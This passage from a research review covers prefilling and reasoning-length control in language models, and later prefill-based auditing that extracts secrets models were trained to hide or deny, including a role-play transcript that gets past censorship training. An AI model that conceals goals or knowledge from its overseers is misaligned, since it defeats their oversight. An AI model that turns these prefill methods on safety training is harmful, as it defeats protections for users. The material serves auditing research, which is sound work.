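The strongest model, R1-Qwen 32B, gained nothing from "Wait". It kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, so the lack of improvement isn't only because most of its answers were already right. In Tsui's experiments, "Wait" greatly helped models without reasoning to correct errors in their own replies. It probably did so by prompting them to check their answers, which R1-Qwen 32B had already learned to do in training. By the time R1-Qwen 32B would stop, it has usually checked its answer, and another cue mostly makes it repeat itself.

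Too many extensions can also do harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. They suggest that longer reasoning makes answers more variable. In their simplified account, a model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², centered at a distance d from the right answer, and the reward is a bell curve with variance τ² around the right answer. The average reward is then

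1/√(2π(τ² + σ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(τ² + σ²))).

As σ² grows, this rises until τ² + σ² = d² and then falls. A weak model with a large d can therefore gain from more varied answers, but more variation can only hurt a model whose answers are already close to the right one. Real answers aren't points on a line, and the researchers checked that longer reasoning makes answers more uncertain, but only on the 1.5B model. In Wu's test, R1-Qwen 32B neither gained nor lost, because its answers hardly varied.

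The best length also depends on the problem. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), accuracy on easy math problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, additional tokens made R1-Qwen 32B less accurate. *Concise-9B* (2026) argues that larger budgets help because they let long traces finish. Longer traces were less often correct, partly because hard problems lead to longer traces.

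Ending the reasoning is useful simply because a model that runs out of tokens gives no answer. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,000 tokens per question. On graduate-level science questions, it ran out 96% of the time. Closing its reasoning and prompting it for an answer raised accuracy by 56 percentage points on those questions and by 9 on AIME problems. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found a similar benefit for models up to Qwen3-14B, but the version that closed the reasoning early also had a larger total token allowance, so the effect of closing early can't be separated from the effect of the extra tokens.

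Adding words doesn't always undo what training has done to a model's reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 35 points higher than the original at that limit, but 30 points lower when both could use 64,000 tokens. The trained model had learned to stop early. Adding "Wait" up to four times made it write more. At the larger limit, however, its AIME accuracy didn't change, and its science and programming scores rose by only 3 and 5 points.

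### Drawing out what a model conceals

Prefills can also help an auditor uncover information that a model has been trained to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The second followed an instruction encoded in Base64 without revealing its content. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The second was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other two were versions of Gemma 2 9B.

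The researchers asked for the secret and started the reply with words such as "My secret is:". A smaller model, the auditor, read the completion and guessed the secret. It guessed correctly more than 90% of the time when the secret was the coded instruction or the user's gender. Letting the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret, worked about as well. Both methods mostly failed with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

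Methods that read the model's internal activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. A model that refuses a direct question may not need to represent the secret at that moment, whereas a prefill makes the secret the natural next word. These tests were easier than a real audit, because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and had a 50% chance of getting the gender right by guessing at random. A model without a secret would also complete "My secret is:", so a real auditor would need other evidence that the completion is true.

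In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already conceal information because their Chinese developers trained them to avoid or misrepresent sensitive political subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The researchers asked the models 90 questions about such subjects and counted how many of about 1,500 known facts their answers mentioned.

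Starting the reply with a rewording of the question led Qwen3-32B to reveal more correct facts. An opening without the chat template led it to reveal even more, partly because the completions were longer. This opening was a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer, and the model continued as the "Unbiased AI". Having the model write the user's next message had worked well on the artificial secrets, but here it made the model's answers less honest than they were with no intervention.

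Openings were harder to use on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which has no non-reasoning mode. The model wrote a reasoning trace even when the researchers closed the reasoning block immediately, and prefilling its reply increased the number of false statements. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked better for this model than any opening, and raised the share of facts recovered over ten attempts from 26% to 73%.

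The transcript method also worked on three much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. But each developer had censored its models differently, so the results can't show whether the method works better as capability rises. Casademunt and colleagues note that the censorship training may simply have been weak.

### Limits of ability and access

An opening helps only if the model can continue it successfully. In Li and Goyal's tests, models rarely solved problems beyond their ability even when a stronger model had written the start of the solution. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, found that strong models could make almost full use of another model's compact reasoning, while weak models used only part of it but still did better than without it. A stronger model can therefore gain more from an opening that contains material it has to work with,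 even though it gains less from a format prefill or another "Wait".

These methods also require the ability to write in the model's turn. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* warns that a public interface for editing a model's reasoning would also help attackers get past its safety training. A company that rejects prefills for this reason also takes them away from its customers and outside auditors. The company can still use them, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model.

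Auditors could not always prefill a model's reply even before Anthropic withdrew prefilling from its newer models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests a method that trains models to admit hidden objectives, and comparing it with prefilling required an interface that allowed both. OpenAI's allowed only training, and Anthropic's allowed only prefilling. For OpenAI's models, the paper falls back on inserting complete earlier turns, which it describes as a weaker method. Auditors who can prefill must also allow for the possibility that the model notices the inserted text.

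Training a model to resist openings can have a similar drawback. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on wrong starts, it also benefited less from correct ones. A developer could try to train a model to respond to an opening based on its content, so that it abandons a harmful or mistaken start and continues a sound one. That might keep format prefills and safety reminders effective. It would help auditors less, because an opening meant to expose a secret, like a harmful one, leads toward content the model has learned to withhold.
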